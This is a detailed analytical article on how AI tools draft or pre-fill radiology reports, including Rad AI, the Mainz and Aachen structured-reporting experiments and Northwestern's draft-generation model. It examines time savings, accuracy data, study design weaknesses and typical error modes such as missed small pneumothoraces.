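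Rad AI funded the study and helped with the model and the computing. Phadke and colleagues state that the funder had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript, but they list a Rad AI affiliation for all five people who did the statistical analysis, including the one who drafted the paper. Blinding the raters protects against some bias, but it doesn't affect which comparisons a company chooses to make or emphasise.

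The study also did not measure whether radiologists worked faster. In its press release, Rad AI (2026) says that its model produced Impressions "significantly faster" than general-purpose models, but this refers to computing time. That averaged 1.9 seconds for Rad AI's model and 11.6 seconds for GPT-4.1, and a radiologist still has to read and correct the text afterwards.

Rad AI's *Save 60+ minutes per day* makes a larger claim, that radiologists save a median of one hour per shift. In the company's case study of a Colorado practice, however, the average time spent on an Impression fell from 30 to 21 seconds. Saving nine seconds per report, a radiologist would have to write 400 reports in a shift to save an hour. Other practices may write longer Impressions, and dictating less may have benefits besides saving time, but the Colorado figures alone do not support the claim of an hour per shift.

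AuntMinnie's *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?* covers a separate evaluation of 1,800 reports from five hospitals. Raters judged 88.9% of a specialised model's Impressions completely consistent with the original report, compared with 43.1% for the general-purpose GPT-4o. About one in nine of the specialised model's Impressions had some inconsistency. GPT-4o also did much worse than GPT-4.1 did in Florida, where radiologists objected to the length of the model's Impressions but rated them as highly for correctness as human ones. GPT-4.1 is a newer model and had detailed instructions, and the two groups of raters may have applied different standards.

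Specialised models may not transfer well between hospitals. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* measured how closely a model's wording matched that of radiologists. For MRI, the score was 51 at one San Francisco hospital and 25 at another under the same institution. A low score can mean different wording rather than a wrong conclusion, but radiologists at the second hospital would probably have more to rewrite. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this kind of mismatch by showing general-purpose models earlier reports of similar cases.

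Software that writes an Impression from the radiologist's findings may be more likely to drop details and qualifiers than diagnoses. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested models that rewrite Impressions for patients. The models lost descriptions, anatomical details and expressions of confidence more often than the disease itself. Writing an Impression for doctors is a different task, but a similar error could turn "possible small pneumothorax" into "pneumothorax".

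### What can change between dictation and sign-off

The radiologist keeps control of which findings are present and how severe they are only if the software preserves what they said. Speech recognition can introduce an error before the software sorts anything. Vosshenrich and colleagues cite overall error rates of up to 7.4% in medical dictation, and wrote in 2020 that proofreading was still the only way to find these errors. If speech recognition turns "one" into "none", as it did in Basel, sorting software may put "none" in the field, and Impression software may then leave the finding out. The mistake could be harder to notice in a neat form than in an awkward sentence.

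Software can also add statements that the radiologist never made. The company New Lantern recommends that radiologists dictate only positive findings and skip the headings. This shortens dictation, but the software then has to supply the negative statements. As with default text, if the radiologist overlooks a pneumothorax, "No pneumothorax" could appear in the report.

Recommendations raise a similar problem. Rad AI advertises that its product automatically inserts advice from clinical guidelines. This may help a radiologist who would otherwise forget to recommend a follow-up scan, but it also means the report can include a recommendation the radiologist didn't think of. The radiologist then needs to check that the guideline applies.

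Radiologists can check rearranged dictation more easily than an AI's reading of an image, because they have just said the words and can compare the report with them. This comparison works best if the software keeps the original text. The Munich system links every structured report to its source, and a live product could use similar links to highlight any sentence that has no basis in the dictation.

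## AI that fills in the fields of a structured report

When AI pre-fills a report, radiologists have no words of their own to compare it with, so they can check an entry only by looking at the image. Two German experiments, in Mainz and Aachen, measured how pre-filling affects reporting times. Both compared free text, an ordinary template and a pre-filled template on chest radiographs. In Mainz, the residents saw the AI's results with all three methods, while in Aachen the results appeared only in the pre-filled template.

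### From the AI's output to the form

AI products that detect abnormalities usually show their results in a separate window or as a marked copy of the image in the PACS. The radiologist must then enter the results in the report by hand. Jorg and colleagues also noted that a ward doctor can open a marked image in the PACS before any radiologist has checked it, and may treat a patient because of an AI error.

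Their pipeline sends the results to the reporting form instead. The AI, a commercial product from the Bucharest company Rayscape, looks for about ten kinds of abnormality, including pneumothorax, effusion, opacities and fractures. For each one, it reports the side, the height in the lung (upper, middle or lower) and a probability. The results reach the radiologist in five steps.

1. The AI saves its results as a DICOM SR object. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the standard format for medical images, and SR stands for structured reporting. The name is confusing, because this is a data file for other software to read and not the structured report that a radiologist signs.
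2. The reporting platform converts the file to XML, a general text format that puts a label on every piece of data.
3. Software uses the labels to pick out single items and copies them to an intermediate data sheet. The sheet contains each finding, its probability, the image it belongs to and the coordinates of the outline that the AI drew around it.
4. The findings, with their positions and probabilities, go on to the template. The coordinates stay behind.
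5. The radiologist opens the form and accepts, changes or rejects each entry, and adds anything that the AI missed.

The transfer takes a few seconds. Two board-certified radiologists tested it by comparing 60 marked radiographs with the forms that the pipeline had produced from them. The pipeline had transferred all 294 AI findings correctly. Jorg and colleagues did not count the AI's false alarms or misses, so the test did not measure whether the findings were true.

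Building such a connection still takes a lot of work. The Mainz department has to link each new AI product to the platform separately and write a template for it. IHE, the initiative behind the template standard, has tried to make this easier. Its AI Results profile, described by Pinto dos Santos and colleagues, sets out how AI tools can pass their output to reporting software.

### What automatic transfer saved in Mainz

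Three residents then reported the same 60 examinations at the start of their shifts, without time pressure. Each wrote 20 reports in free text, 20 in an ordinary template and 20 in the pre-filled form. Across the three residents, every examination was reported once in each format.

Reports took 66.8 seconds on average with the pre-filled form, about 19 seconds (22%) less than with free text or the ordinary template, which each took about 86 seconds.

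The residents had the AI's marked image in front of them for all 180 reports. With free text and the ordinary template, they had to enter the AI's findings themselves, so the 19 seconds is the time they saved when software entered the findings for them. The AI marked about five findings per image, so automatic transfer saved roughly four seconds per finding. The experiment cannot show whether AI detection makes a radiologist faster or slower, because nobody reported without it.

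The quality ratings fit this reading. The two board-certified radiologists agreed on a correct report for each examination and scored the residents' versions against it from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.18 for free text, 4.41 for the ordinary template and 4.51 for the pre-filled one. Correctness averaged 3.15, 4.41 and 4.40. Scores rose with the template, and pre-filling added no significant improvement, as expected given that the AI's findings were available every time. The low scores for free text are more surprising, because residents writing free text had the same marked images. They may have left findings out when they had to put them into words. The raters could also see which format they were scoring, which may have affected the scores.

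### The Aachen experiment

The eight readers in the Aachen experiment (Khoobi et al., *Radiology*, 2026) first saw the AI's results in their last session, so the results were new information. Most of the 35 radiographs were normal or had mild findings.

Four of the readers were novices (two students and two residents) who had reported an average of 75 chest radiographs. The other four were residents who had reported about 4,500 each. The screen showed the report on the left half and the image on the right, and an eye tracker in the monitor recorded where each reader looked.

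The template had eight menus for five types of finding, because effusion, opacities and atelectasis each had separate menus for the left and right sides. Heart size had its own scale, and the other menus offered none, questionable, mild, moderate and severe. The hospital had trained the AI, a neural network, on 122,294 of its own intensive care radiographs, using grades that its radiologists had recorded in routine reports. Unlike the Mainz product, the AI could therefore fill in how severe a finding was as well as whether it was present.

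The average times per image can be split into the part that the template saved and the part that pre-filling saved.

| Readers | Free text | Empty template | Pre-filled template | Saved by the template | Saved by pre-filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 88.1 s | 37.3 s | 25.0 s | 50.8 s | 12.3 s |
| Four novices | 114.0 s | 51.0 s | 31.1 s | 63.0 s | 19.9 s |
| Four more experienced readers | 62.2 s | 23.6 s | 18.8 s | 38.6 s | 4.8 s |

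About four-fifths of the fall from 88 to 25 seconds came from the template, which needs no AI. For the more experienced readers, pre-filling saved only 4.8 seconds, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). This does not rule out an effect, because four readers are very few. The 4.8 seconds is still a fifth of the time they took with the empty template, close to the proportion saved in Mainz.

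None of the eight was board-certified. If the difference between the two groups is a guide, fully trained radiologists would save fewer seconds than the novices did.

### What the agreement scores mean

To compare the readers' grades with the majority vote of the six experts, Khoobi and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa (κ), a score for how well two sets of grades agree. Kappa differs from a plain percentage in two ways: it penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and it allows for agreement that would happen by chance. Its standard formula is

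$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of grades. $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases that the experts put in grade $i$ and the reader in grade $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected there by chance, if the reader had used each grade as often as they actually did but without looking at the images. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 0 when the two grades match. With five grades, calling a mild effusion moderate is one step off and has a weight of 1/16, while calling it severe is two steps off and has a weight of 4/16. Reporting a severe effusion as "none" has the full weight of 1. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

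Suppose the experts see no effusion on 60 of 100 images and a mild one on 40. A reader also reports 60 and 40 but disagrees with the experts on 20 images, ten in each direction. "None" and "mild" are two steps apart, so each disagreement has a weight of 0.25, and the weighted disagreement is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. A reader who assigned the same grades at random would disagree on 48 images on average, giving a weighted disagreement of 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.12. κ is therefore 1 − 0.05/0.12, or about 0.58.

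That is also the readers' average for free text in Aachen. They scored 0.60 with the empty template, which was not a significant change, and 0.71 with the pre-filled one. The novices improved most, from 0.54 with either free text or the empty template to 0.71 with the pre-filled one. The more experienced readers scored 0.62 with free text, 0.66 with the empty template and 0.71 with the pre-filled one, so pre-filling removed the gap between the groups.

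The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers made its entries worse on balance and must have overruled some correct ones. The comparison favoured the AI, because it had learned to grade from the same hospital's reports, and Khoobi and colleagues did not test it on images from elsewhere.

Kappa combines missed and false findings in a single number. The supplementary data also list separate counts of each, regardless of severity, across roughly 2,200 menu entries or equivalent free-text statements per session.

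| | Free text | Empty template | Pre-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed findings (omission errors) | 137 | 107 | 89 |
| False findings (commission errors) | 371 | 451 | 311 |

The empty template reduced missed findings (omission errors) but increased false ones (commission errors). The whole increase came from novices, whose false findings rose from 196 to 291, perhaps because beginners are inclined to choose something when every abnormality has a menu. More experienced readers reported slightly fewer false findings (160 instead of 175) and missed slightly more real ones (70 instead of 59). Some may have left a menu at "none" when they should have changed it, but differences this small could be due to chance.

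Compared with the empty template, AI pre-filling mainly reduced false findings. Readers reported 140 fewer abnormalities that were not there, but missed only 18 fewer real ones. Khoobi and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy mainly to better sensitivity, the share of real findings that readers reported. This fits the comparison with free text, where sensitivity rose from 84% to 90%.

The readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Six of the eight felt very confident when writing free text and five when using the pre-filled form, although they were most accurate with the form. All eight were satisfied with the pre-filled form and six called the AI very useful, but six also had little trust in its suggestions. The instructions had described the AI as a work in progress that might make mistakes.

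### Why the template saved time only in Aachen

The template itself saved 51 seconds in Aachen and no time in Mainz. Free-text times were almost identical, so the difference comes from the time readers took with the templates, 37 seconds in Aachen and 86 in Mainz.

The Aachen template was very short, with only eight menus. Going by the experts' grades, an average image needed changes to the default text in only about three of them, and a reader who saw nothing wrong could submit the form unchanged. The Mainz residents had to enter about five AI findings per image, and their positions, by hand. Those findings could include abnormalities that the Aachen form had no menu for.

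A longer template can be slower than free text. In *Structured reporting of head and neck ultrasound examinations*, nine examiners averaged 176.5 seconds per template and 107.3 seconds per free-text report. The templates scored 94.4% for completeness and the free-text reports 45.6%, so the examiners spent the extra time recording more.

Typing also made free text slow in Aachen, although the readers had keyboard shortcuts for common phrases, as they do in their normal work. Eye tracking recorded them looking at the image or the report for only about 42 of the 88 seconds with free text, compared with 22 or 23 of the 37 seconds with the empty template. The time spent looking at neither fell from about 46 seconds to 15, which accounts for about 31 of the 51 seconds the template saved. The readers probably spent much of the time away from the image and report looking at the keyboard, though gaps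 in the tracking and pauses between images may account for some of it.

Jorg and colleagues do not say whether their residents typed or dictated. If the residents dictated, they had less of this time to save, which would help explain why the template made no difference to them.

The fixed order of the sessions may have added to the effect in Aachen, but Khoobi and colleagues think learning played little part. They note that accuracy did not improve between the first two sessions, nobody received feedback and the times fell abruptly. The first point is less convincing for speed, since people can get faster at a task without getting more accurate. Still, the time fell by more than half after a break of at least two weeks, and practice alone is unlikely to explain that.

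The results from the two hospitals are closer for pre-filling, which saved 12 seconds in Aachen and 19 in Mainz. The Aachen figure includes any time saved in finding and grading abnormalities, minus the time spent checking the AI, while the Mainz figure covers only copying. Even so, both come to roughly four seconds per abnormal finding, counting the AI's findings in Mainz and the experts' in Aachen. This may be a coincidence, but it makes sense if most of the benefit comes from sparing the radiologist clicks and typing. In that case, pre-filling would save almost no time on a normal image if the form already starts at "none".

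### Where the readers looked

In Khoobi and colleagues' study, readers using structured reports gave the image a larger share of their attention but looked at it for less time. An eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. With free text, readers fixated on the image for 18.2 seconds and on the report for 11.4. With the empty template the times were 11.3 and 4.8 seconds, and with the pre-filled one 7.6 and 3.6. The image's share rose from about 61% to 70% and then stayed much the same. Khoobi and colleagues conclude that structured reporting directs attention towards the image, which is true of this share but not of the number of seconds.

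Novices' fixation time on the image changed most, falling from 28.4 seconds with free text to 16.5 with the empty template and 8.8 with the pre-filled one. The more experienced readers spent 8.1 seconds with free text, and their times of 6.1 and 6.5 seconds with the templates were not significantly different.

*Structured Reporting Improves Radiography Workflow* reports that pre-filling the template did not substantially change how readers searched the image compared with the empty template. The difference was not statistically significant, but the novices' time on the image nearly halved between those two sessions. A comparison of four people can easily miss a real change of that size.

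The readers may have looked at the image less because they were looking more efficiently. Their accuracy supports this for the five types of finding in the template, since it held up with the empty form and improved with the AI. The experiment does not show whether the same is true for anything else on the image.

Maps of the readers' gaze show that, with both versions of the template, they concentrated on the central and lower parts of the lungs, where they needed to look to fill in the menus. They tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the lungs and heart. Khoobi and colleagues scaled the colours of each map separately, so this is a visual impression and not a measured difference.

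A reader using the Aachen template would have had no field for the pneumothorax in the invented case, and less reason to look at the top of the right lung, where it is. The version for patients covers such findings, and abnormalities of bone and soft tissue, on further screens, which take time to go through. Khoobi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may have come from readers concentrating on the listed items.

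### Pre-filled findings in daily practice

A Swiss study of knee MRI supports the idea that AI saves time only when its results go straight into the report. Dargan covers the study in the daily bulletin of RSNA's 2025 meeting. The AI assesses the cartilage, the menisci (the pads of cartilage between the bones) and the main ligaments. Eight radiologists at ten private centres, four specialists in bones and joints and four generalists, reported 1,285 examinations. They worked without AI, with the AI's results displayed in the PACS, or with a form that the AI had pre-filled.

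The pre-filled form shortened reporting by 13.4% overall and by 17.5% for the generalists. The specialists saved less, which the lead researcher, Benoit Rizk, attributes to their already efficient routines. Showing the results only in the PACS saved no time and sometimes made reporting slightly slower. The residents in the Mainz experiment also lost time by transferring AI findings themselves.

The order of the stages weakens the comparison. According to Carey in *Good news, bad news about AI for knee MRI reports*, the radiologists worked first without AI, then with the results in the PACS and finally with the pre-filled form, between September 2023 and October 2024. By the last stage they had had months to get used to the AI, and other things at the centres may have changed too. However, the times come from the centres' own information systems, as Yee notes in *AI-assisted reporting for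 knee MRI enhances workflow efficiency*, so they reflect ordinary work with real patients.

Six of the eight radiologists thought the AI made their work easier, and five liked having its results in the form, particularly for straightforward cases. The conference reports don't include error rates, which would be especially useful here because the Swiss system fills in the Impression as well as the Findings. If the AI wrongly reported a torn ligament, the radiologist might have to correct both sections.

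### Copying measurements

A radiologist has to interpret the scan to check whether a ligament is torn, but a measurement can be much easier to check because the correct number may already be on the screen. The ease of checking a measurement depends on where the number comes from.

Ultrasound is the simplest case. The person doing the scan measures organs on the machine. Traditionally, they wrote the values on a sheet of paper for the radiologist to dictate, but many machines can now send them to the report in the DICOM SR format. In AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report from an imaging informatics conference, the researcher Horii describes a significant drop in dictation time. He believed that errors had fallen too, but had no proof. Health Imaging's *Auto-filling ultrasound software significantly decreases errors in radiology reports* describes a later study at the Montefiore Medical Center in New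 York that found fewer errors.

Bone-density scanners also produce the numbers themselves, but extracting them can be awkward because each manufacturer has its own data format. AuntMinnie's *AI system cuts DEXA turnaround time, improves reports* (August 2026) describes a workaround from Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia. The software reads the numbers from the scanner's images using optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text. It then applies fixed rules to assign the diagnostic category, compare the values with earlier scans and complete the report.

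The median time to create a report fell from 3.48 to 0.87 minutes at two academic sites and from 1.42 to 0.63 minutes at two community sites. The researchers checked 100 examinations per site against the original images. At the academic sites, 99.9% of the numbers in the software's unedited reports were correct, compared with 99.4% in the reports written by people. At the community sites, all of the software's reports were complete, compared with 45% of the earlier reports.

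The researchers compared periods before and after the change, so they cannot attribute every improvement to the software. At the community sites, for instance, the median wait for a signed report fell from 133.8 to 42.1 hours, although the software saved less than a minute of work per report. Nearly all of the gain must have come from scans spending less time waiting. Radiologists may have stopped putting off a tedious job, or staffing may have changed.

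A radiologist can catch copying mistakes in a bone-density entry by comparing the number in the report with the one on the scanner's image, but that won't reveal measurement mistakes. *BatchBMD as an Efficient and Accurate Dual-Energy X-ray Absorptiometry Report Generator* lists typing and dictation slips, as well as measuring the wrong region of bone, among the common errors in these reports. Automatic copying should prevent the slips, but the software will still copy a number measured from the wrong region. To notice that error, the radiologist has to look at the region marked on the image.

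In other systems, the AI makes the measurement itself. *Automated Integration of AI Results into Radiology Reports Using Common Data Elements* (Mehdiratta, Duda et al., 2025) describes a system at the University of Pennsylvania that outlines the liver and spleen on CT scans. It calculates each organ's volume and attenuation (how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays). A liver with much lower attenuation than the spleen probably contains too much fat. In one example, the AI measured an attenuation of 25 units for the liver and 47 for the spleen. Between May 2023 and February 2024, it analysed 3,920 examinations and classed 339 as showing fatty liver.

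The numbers are sent as DICOM SR, as in Mainz, but each has an identifier from the shared set of common data elements. Liver volume in millilitres, for example, is RDE1220. The software puts the value in the template field with the same identifier. Mehdiratta and colleagues use the diameter of the aorta to show what could go wrong without shared definitions. A number alone might be in millimetres or centimetres, and it might include or exclude the vessel's wall. The AI might have measured straight from front to back or at right angles to the vessel. A correct measurement could then end up in a field where it means something else.

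Mehdiratta and colleagues write that automatic transfer eliminates copying errors. The AI can still outline an organ incorrectly, and the radiologist has no scanner reading to compare the volume with. The system therefore sends the PACS a copy of the scan with the organs coloured in. The radiologist can see from the colours whether the AI has included part of the stomach in the liver, but can't confirm that the liver measures exactly 3,010 millilitres. The template leaves the conclusion to the radiologist, who chooses a description such as "steatosis" (fatty liver) from a list.

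The same group's *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* adds that the values appear only when the radiologist calls up the template. The system also keeps every AI value in a database for quality control, so the AI's measurements can be looked up later. The Mainz platform deletes the AI's DICOM SR file after converting it and stores the contents of the final report.

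Some numbers in a report are judgements. A child's bone age, for example, is an estimate of skeletal maturity, which a radiologist traditionally makes by comparing a hand X-ray with pictures in an atlas. Checking an AI's estimate means repeating that comparison, at least roughly. Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times* covers a trial at six American radiology departments, which randomly assigned 1,531 examinations to be reported with or without an AI estimate. The radiologists could accept the estimate or change it. With AI, their final answers differed from an expert panel's by 5.4 months on average, compared with 6 months without it, and the median time fell from 142 to 102 seconds.

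Guy's and St Thomas' hospital in London also introduced a bone-age product but found no significant time saving after about three months. The most likely reason, according to *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging*, is that the radiologists had to send each image to the AI by hand.

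## AI that drafts the full findings text

An AI that drafts the full findings text can include findings that have no field in a pre-filled form. Because it writes the sentences, it also chooses how to describe each finding, how much doubt to express and whether to call it new or unchanged. Some systems also draft the Impression.

### How a model turns an image into sentences

Huang and colleagues built a model that drafts radiograph reports at Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago health system with 12 hospitals. It can report on radiographs of any part of the body. An image encoder turns the radiograph into numbers, and a text decoder turns the numbers into a report.

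1. Software crops the black borders from the images and fits them into one square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. All views from the new examination go in the right half. The latest earlier radiograph of the same body part goes in the left half, which stays black if there isn't one.
2. The encoder divides the square into 4,096 small patches and calculates a set of numbers for each.
3. The decoder receives a short text giving the type of examination, the reason for it, the time since the earlier radiograph and the name of a radiologist.
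4. The decoder writes the report piece by piece. A piece can be part of a word, a whole word or a common phrase.

The probability of a whole report is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x, c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\, x,\, c)$$

Here $x$ stands for the images, $c$ for the accompanying text and $w_t$ for the piece in position $t$. At each position, the decoder assigns a probability to each of the roughly 5,000 pieces in its vocabulary, based on the images and everything it has written so far. It then picks one of the more likely pieces, partly at random, so the same radiograph could produce slightly different reports on two runs.

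Huang and colleagues trained the model on about 4.2 million examinations and their reports. Training raises the probability of the words the radiologists wrote, so the model learns what radiologists tend to write about similar images. This makes the drafts fluent, but the model can also learn to make statements that no image supports. For example, radiologists often mention earlier scans or phone calls to a ward, and a model trained on their reports may mention them even when there were none.

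Shrinking the images may also remove some detail. If an examination has three views, they share a space 512 pixels wide, which could make the thin line at the edge of a small pneumothorax harder for the model to detect.

CT is harder because the evidence is spread over many slices. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2026 review, describes CT2Rep, a model that works on the whole volume, and MAIRA-2, which links its statements to regions of the image. A radiologist can use these links to check a sentence against the marked region, but the links don't show findings that the model missed.

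### From the model to the radiologist's screen

When a radiograph is complete at Northwestern, the hospital's systems message a server, which fetches the images and clinical details. The draft is ready in a median of three seconds. One graphics processor, which costs about $4 an hour, handles every radiograph in the health system.

The server sends the text to PowerScribe, the dictation program that the radiologists already used, and places it in a template. Radiologists who want the draft open that template by hand or by voice, and can then keep, dictate over, delete or add sentences. The others pick a different template and dictate as before. Radiologists had to copy text between computers with the DeepSeek-powered system, but they don't have to with this one.

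Only approved senior radiologists can see the drafts, which prevents ward doctors from acting on unchecked AI results, a risk that Jorg and colleagues noted. The radiologist must also attest that they interpreted the images independently and corrected the draft where necessary.

The model learned from reports labelled with radiologists' names, so it can in principle draft in each radiologist's style. In the study, Huang and colleagues gave it one standard name for all chest radiographs and another for everything else, to keep the format uniform. The radiologists therefore had to either keep a colleague's style or edit it into their own. Applied Radiology's news release about the project, *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025), nonetheless describes the drafts as tailored to each radiologist's style.

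### Editing sentences and changing fields

When AI drafts the findings as prose, nothing in the text marks a finding it has left out. A form has a place for every listed finding, so a radiologist who works down the menus comes to "pneumothorax" whether or not the AI has detected one.

For the invented intensive care patient, a draft might read: "Mild left pleural effusion. Hazy opacity in the right lower lung, possibly pneumonia. Heart size is normal." The draft reads as though it were complete. A radiologist who checks it for mistakes will find the false opacity, but to notice the missing pneumothorax, they have to compare the draft with their own reading of the image.

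A model that misses a pneumothorax may well write "No pneumothorax", which is worse than leaving the finding out. Chest reports include those words so often that a model is likely to write them whenever it doesn't detect one. The sentence then works like default text but appears to be an observation about this patient.

For 11 weeks at Northwestern, Huang and colleagues ran software that searched the AI drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces, without showing the alerts to doctors. Radiologists found 33 that met the search criteria and warranted a call to the clinical team, and the software had flagged 24 of them. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant one. The invented patient's small apical pneumothorax is the same kind of case.

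Headings make omissions slightly easier to notice. Northwestern's chest drafts have separate lines for tubes and devices, the heart, the lungs and pleural spaces, and the chest wall, so an empty line would stand out. But the line for the lungs and pleural spaces covers so many possible findings that it is unlikely ever to be empty, even when the draft misses one of them.

Correcting a false finding also takes more work in drafted text. The radiologist has to delete the sentence and correct the Impression to match, whereas in the Mainz form they reject a false opacity with a click.

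Prose does have one clear advantage, which is that a radiologist can add any finding to a draft without needing a field for it.

Mistakes in a draft can sound plausible and be impossible to detect from the wording alone. In one example that Huang and colleagues published, the draft said that fluid in the lungs had improved since the last image, and the radiologist changed this to "unchanged". In another, the draft described the joint spaces of a painful knee as preserved, and the radiologist replaced this with mild narrowing on one side.

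Radiologists changed a lot of the text. The median was 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest radiographs and 63 for other body parts, counting additions, deletions and substitutions. Many of these changes were probably stylistic, which is another drawback of writing every radiologist's drafts in the same style.

### The Northwestern study in live care

Between November 2023 and April 2024, 22 radiologists used the drafts for 11,980 reports, 82% of them on chest radiographs. Reports took an average of 159.8 seconds with a draft and 189.2 seconds without one. The saving of 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, had a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. The clock started when the radiologist opened the examination, so the times include looking at the images.

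The comparison reports came from the same radiologists. For each radiologist, Huang and colleagues took the most recent consecutive reports from before the first use of the tool, matching the numbers of chest and other radiographs that the radiologist later reported with drafts. They left out reports that a trainee had worked on.

This method avoids comparing a fast radiologist with a slow one. However, the earlier reports were consecutive, so they include both easy and hard cases, while the later ones include only cases in which the radiologist chose to use the draft. Radiologists could look at the image before deciding. If they used drafts for straightforward images and dictated the difficult ones from scratch, the drafts would seem to save time even if they saved none. If they instead reserved drafts for long reports, the drafts could seem to save less time than they did.

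Some of the results are evidence against a large bias. The two sets contained similar proportions of each body part, and times were shorter for a wide range of abnormalities. Still, two chest radiographs with the same abnormality can take very different amounts of work.

The radiologists also selected themselves. The study counted only those who had used drafts for at least ten reports, which excluded anyone who tried the tool a few times and gave up.

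In a control group of radiologists who did not use the tool, the average time was 184 seconds before its introduction and 194 seconds afterwards, which was not a significant change. A general speed-up across the department is therefore an unlikely explanation for the faster times with the tool. The comparison can't show whether the choice of cases affected those times, because the control group had no drafts to choose.

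### Who saved the time

The radiologists differed greatly, which the average does not show. Four of the 22 wrote 77% of the reports that used drafts, and only one of those four became much faster.

| Radiologist | Reports with a draft | Time before | Time with a draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,267 | 131.2 s | 128.4 s | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 2,993 | 143.5 s | 84.8 s | 58.7 s |
| 3 | 1,927 | 139.7 s | 138.9 s | 0.8 s |
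| 4 | 1,072 | 133.3 s | 135.8 s | −2.4 s |

Radiologist 2 alone accounts for about four-fifths of the total time saved, based on multiplying each radiologist's saving per report by their number of reports. The other 21 saved an average of about five seconds per report, and seven of the 22 became slower.

Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis 22 times, leaving out a different radiologist each time, and the saving stayed near 30 seconds. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, because the two calculations measure different things. The plain average of the 22 radiologists' savings is 28.5 seconds, very close to the published 29.4. That average gives a radiologist who wrote 20 reports with drafts the same weight as one who wrote 3,267. Several radiologists with few reports saved a minute or more on each, which raises the average.

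A hospital that wants to know how many working hours it would gain needs the average time saved per report. The paper's total of just over 63 hours saved comes to about 19 seconds for each of the 11,980 reports, and that average depends mostly on one person.

The news release mentions gains of up to 40% in some cases. That is accurate for Radiologist 2, who saved 41%, but it would mislead a department that expected the same gain from every radiologist.

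### What happened to accuracy

Eight radiologists checked a sample of 800 reports, half of them written with AI drafts. Four rated the chest reports and four rated the others. They interpreted the images themselves and then scored each report from 1 to 4, without knowing whether AI had drafted it. Accuracy scores (p = 0.41) and the frequency of omissions and unsupported content did not differ significantly between reports written with and without drafts. Chest reports written with drafts scored slightly better for wording.

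This is reassuring about ordinary quality. A sample of 400 assisted reports would probably reveal a broad decline, but it could easily miss a dangerous mistake that occurs once in several hundred reports. The raters also agreed unanimously on only 61% of the reports, which makes small differences harder to detect.

Radiologists added a correction (an addendum) after sign-off to 16 of the 11,980 earlier reports and 17 of the 11,980 written with drafts. An addendum depends on someone noticing the error, so there will be none if a radiologist signs "No pneumothorax" for the invented patient and nobody looks at the image again.

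### Drafts for CT scans

The Northwestern group has since tried drafts for CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) previews results that Huang was due to present at RSNA's 2025 meeting. The study covered 52,230 scans, mostly of the brain, the abdomen and pelvis, or the chest. Drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the reporting time, and the rate of addenda did not differ with and without drafts.

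The 5.7-minute saving on CT reports is about 12 times the saving on radiographs, largely because CT reports take much longer. If that saving was nearly a quarter of the reporting time, the average CT report took well over 20 minutes without AI.

The design had the same weakness, because radiologists again decided when to use a draft, and the comparison reports were a random sample of their own work from just before that period. The option to decline a draft may matter more for CT, where a hard scan can take many minutes longer than an easy one. The results also need more caution than those of the radiograph study because they come from a conference and addenda were the only measure of quality.

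### Five readers, one of them sceptical

Reader studies avoid the problem of chosen cases. Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham in Boston led one that appeared in *Radiology* in March 2025. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes how five radiologists reported 758 chest radiographs from a public collection. They worked without AI in the first session and edited drafts from AIRead, a model made by the Korean company Soombit.ai, in the second.

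With AI, average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Readers also missed fewer abnormalities. Their sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and from 84.3% to 90.8% for an abnormal outline of the mediastinum (the central part of the chest). Two experienced thoracic radiologists rated the final reports. The median scores were the same with and without AI, but scores overall were significantly better with it.

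One of the five readers became slower. Hong's team described this reader as sceptical of the drafts throughout, whereas the others tended to accept them. That could explain the slowdown, because a reader who doubts every sentence has to read the image and then check the text against it. If so, some of the others' speed may have come from checking less. This may not have harmed their reports, since their sensitivity rose, but one reader is too few to show how trust, speed and accuracy are related.

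Two features of the study may have favoured the AI. The session with drafts always came second, so practice could have shortened the times. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, also notes that the study's corresponding author disclosed a job with the model's developer.

Hong's team published another paper in September 2025. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* reports that reading times fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds between the start and the end of the experiment. The readers had drafts throughout, so the fall shows how much faster they became as they got used to the drafts. It can't show how much time the drafts saved compared with working without them.

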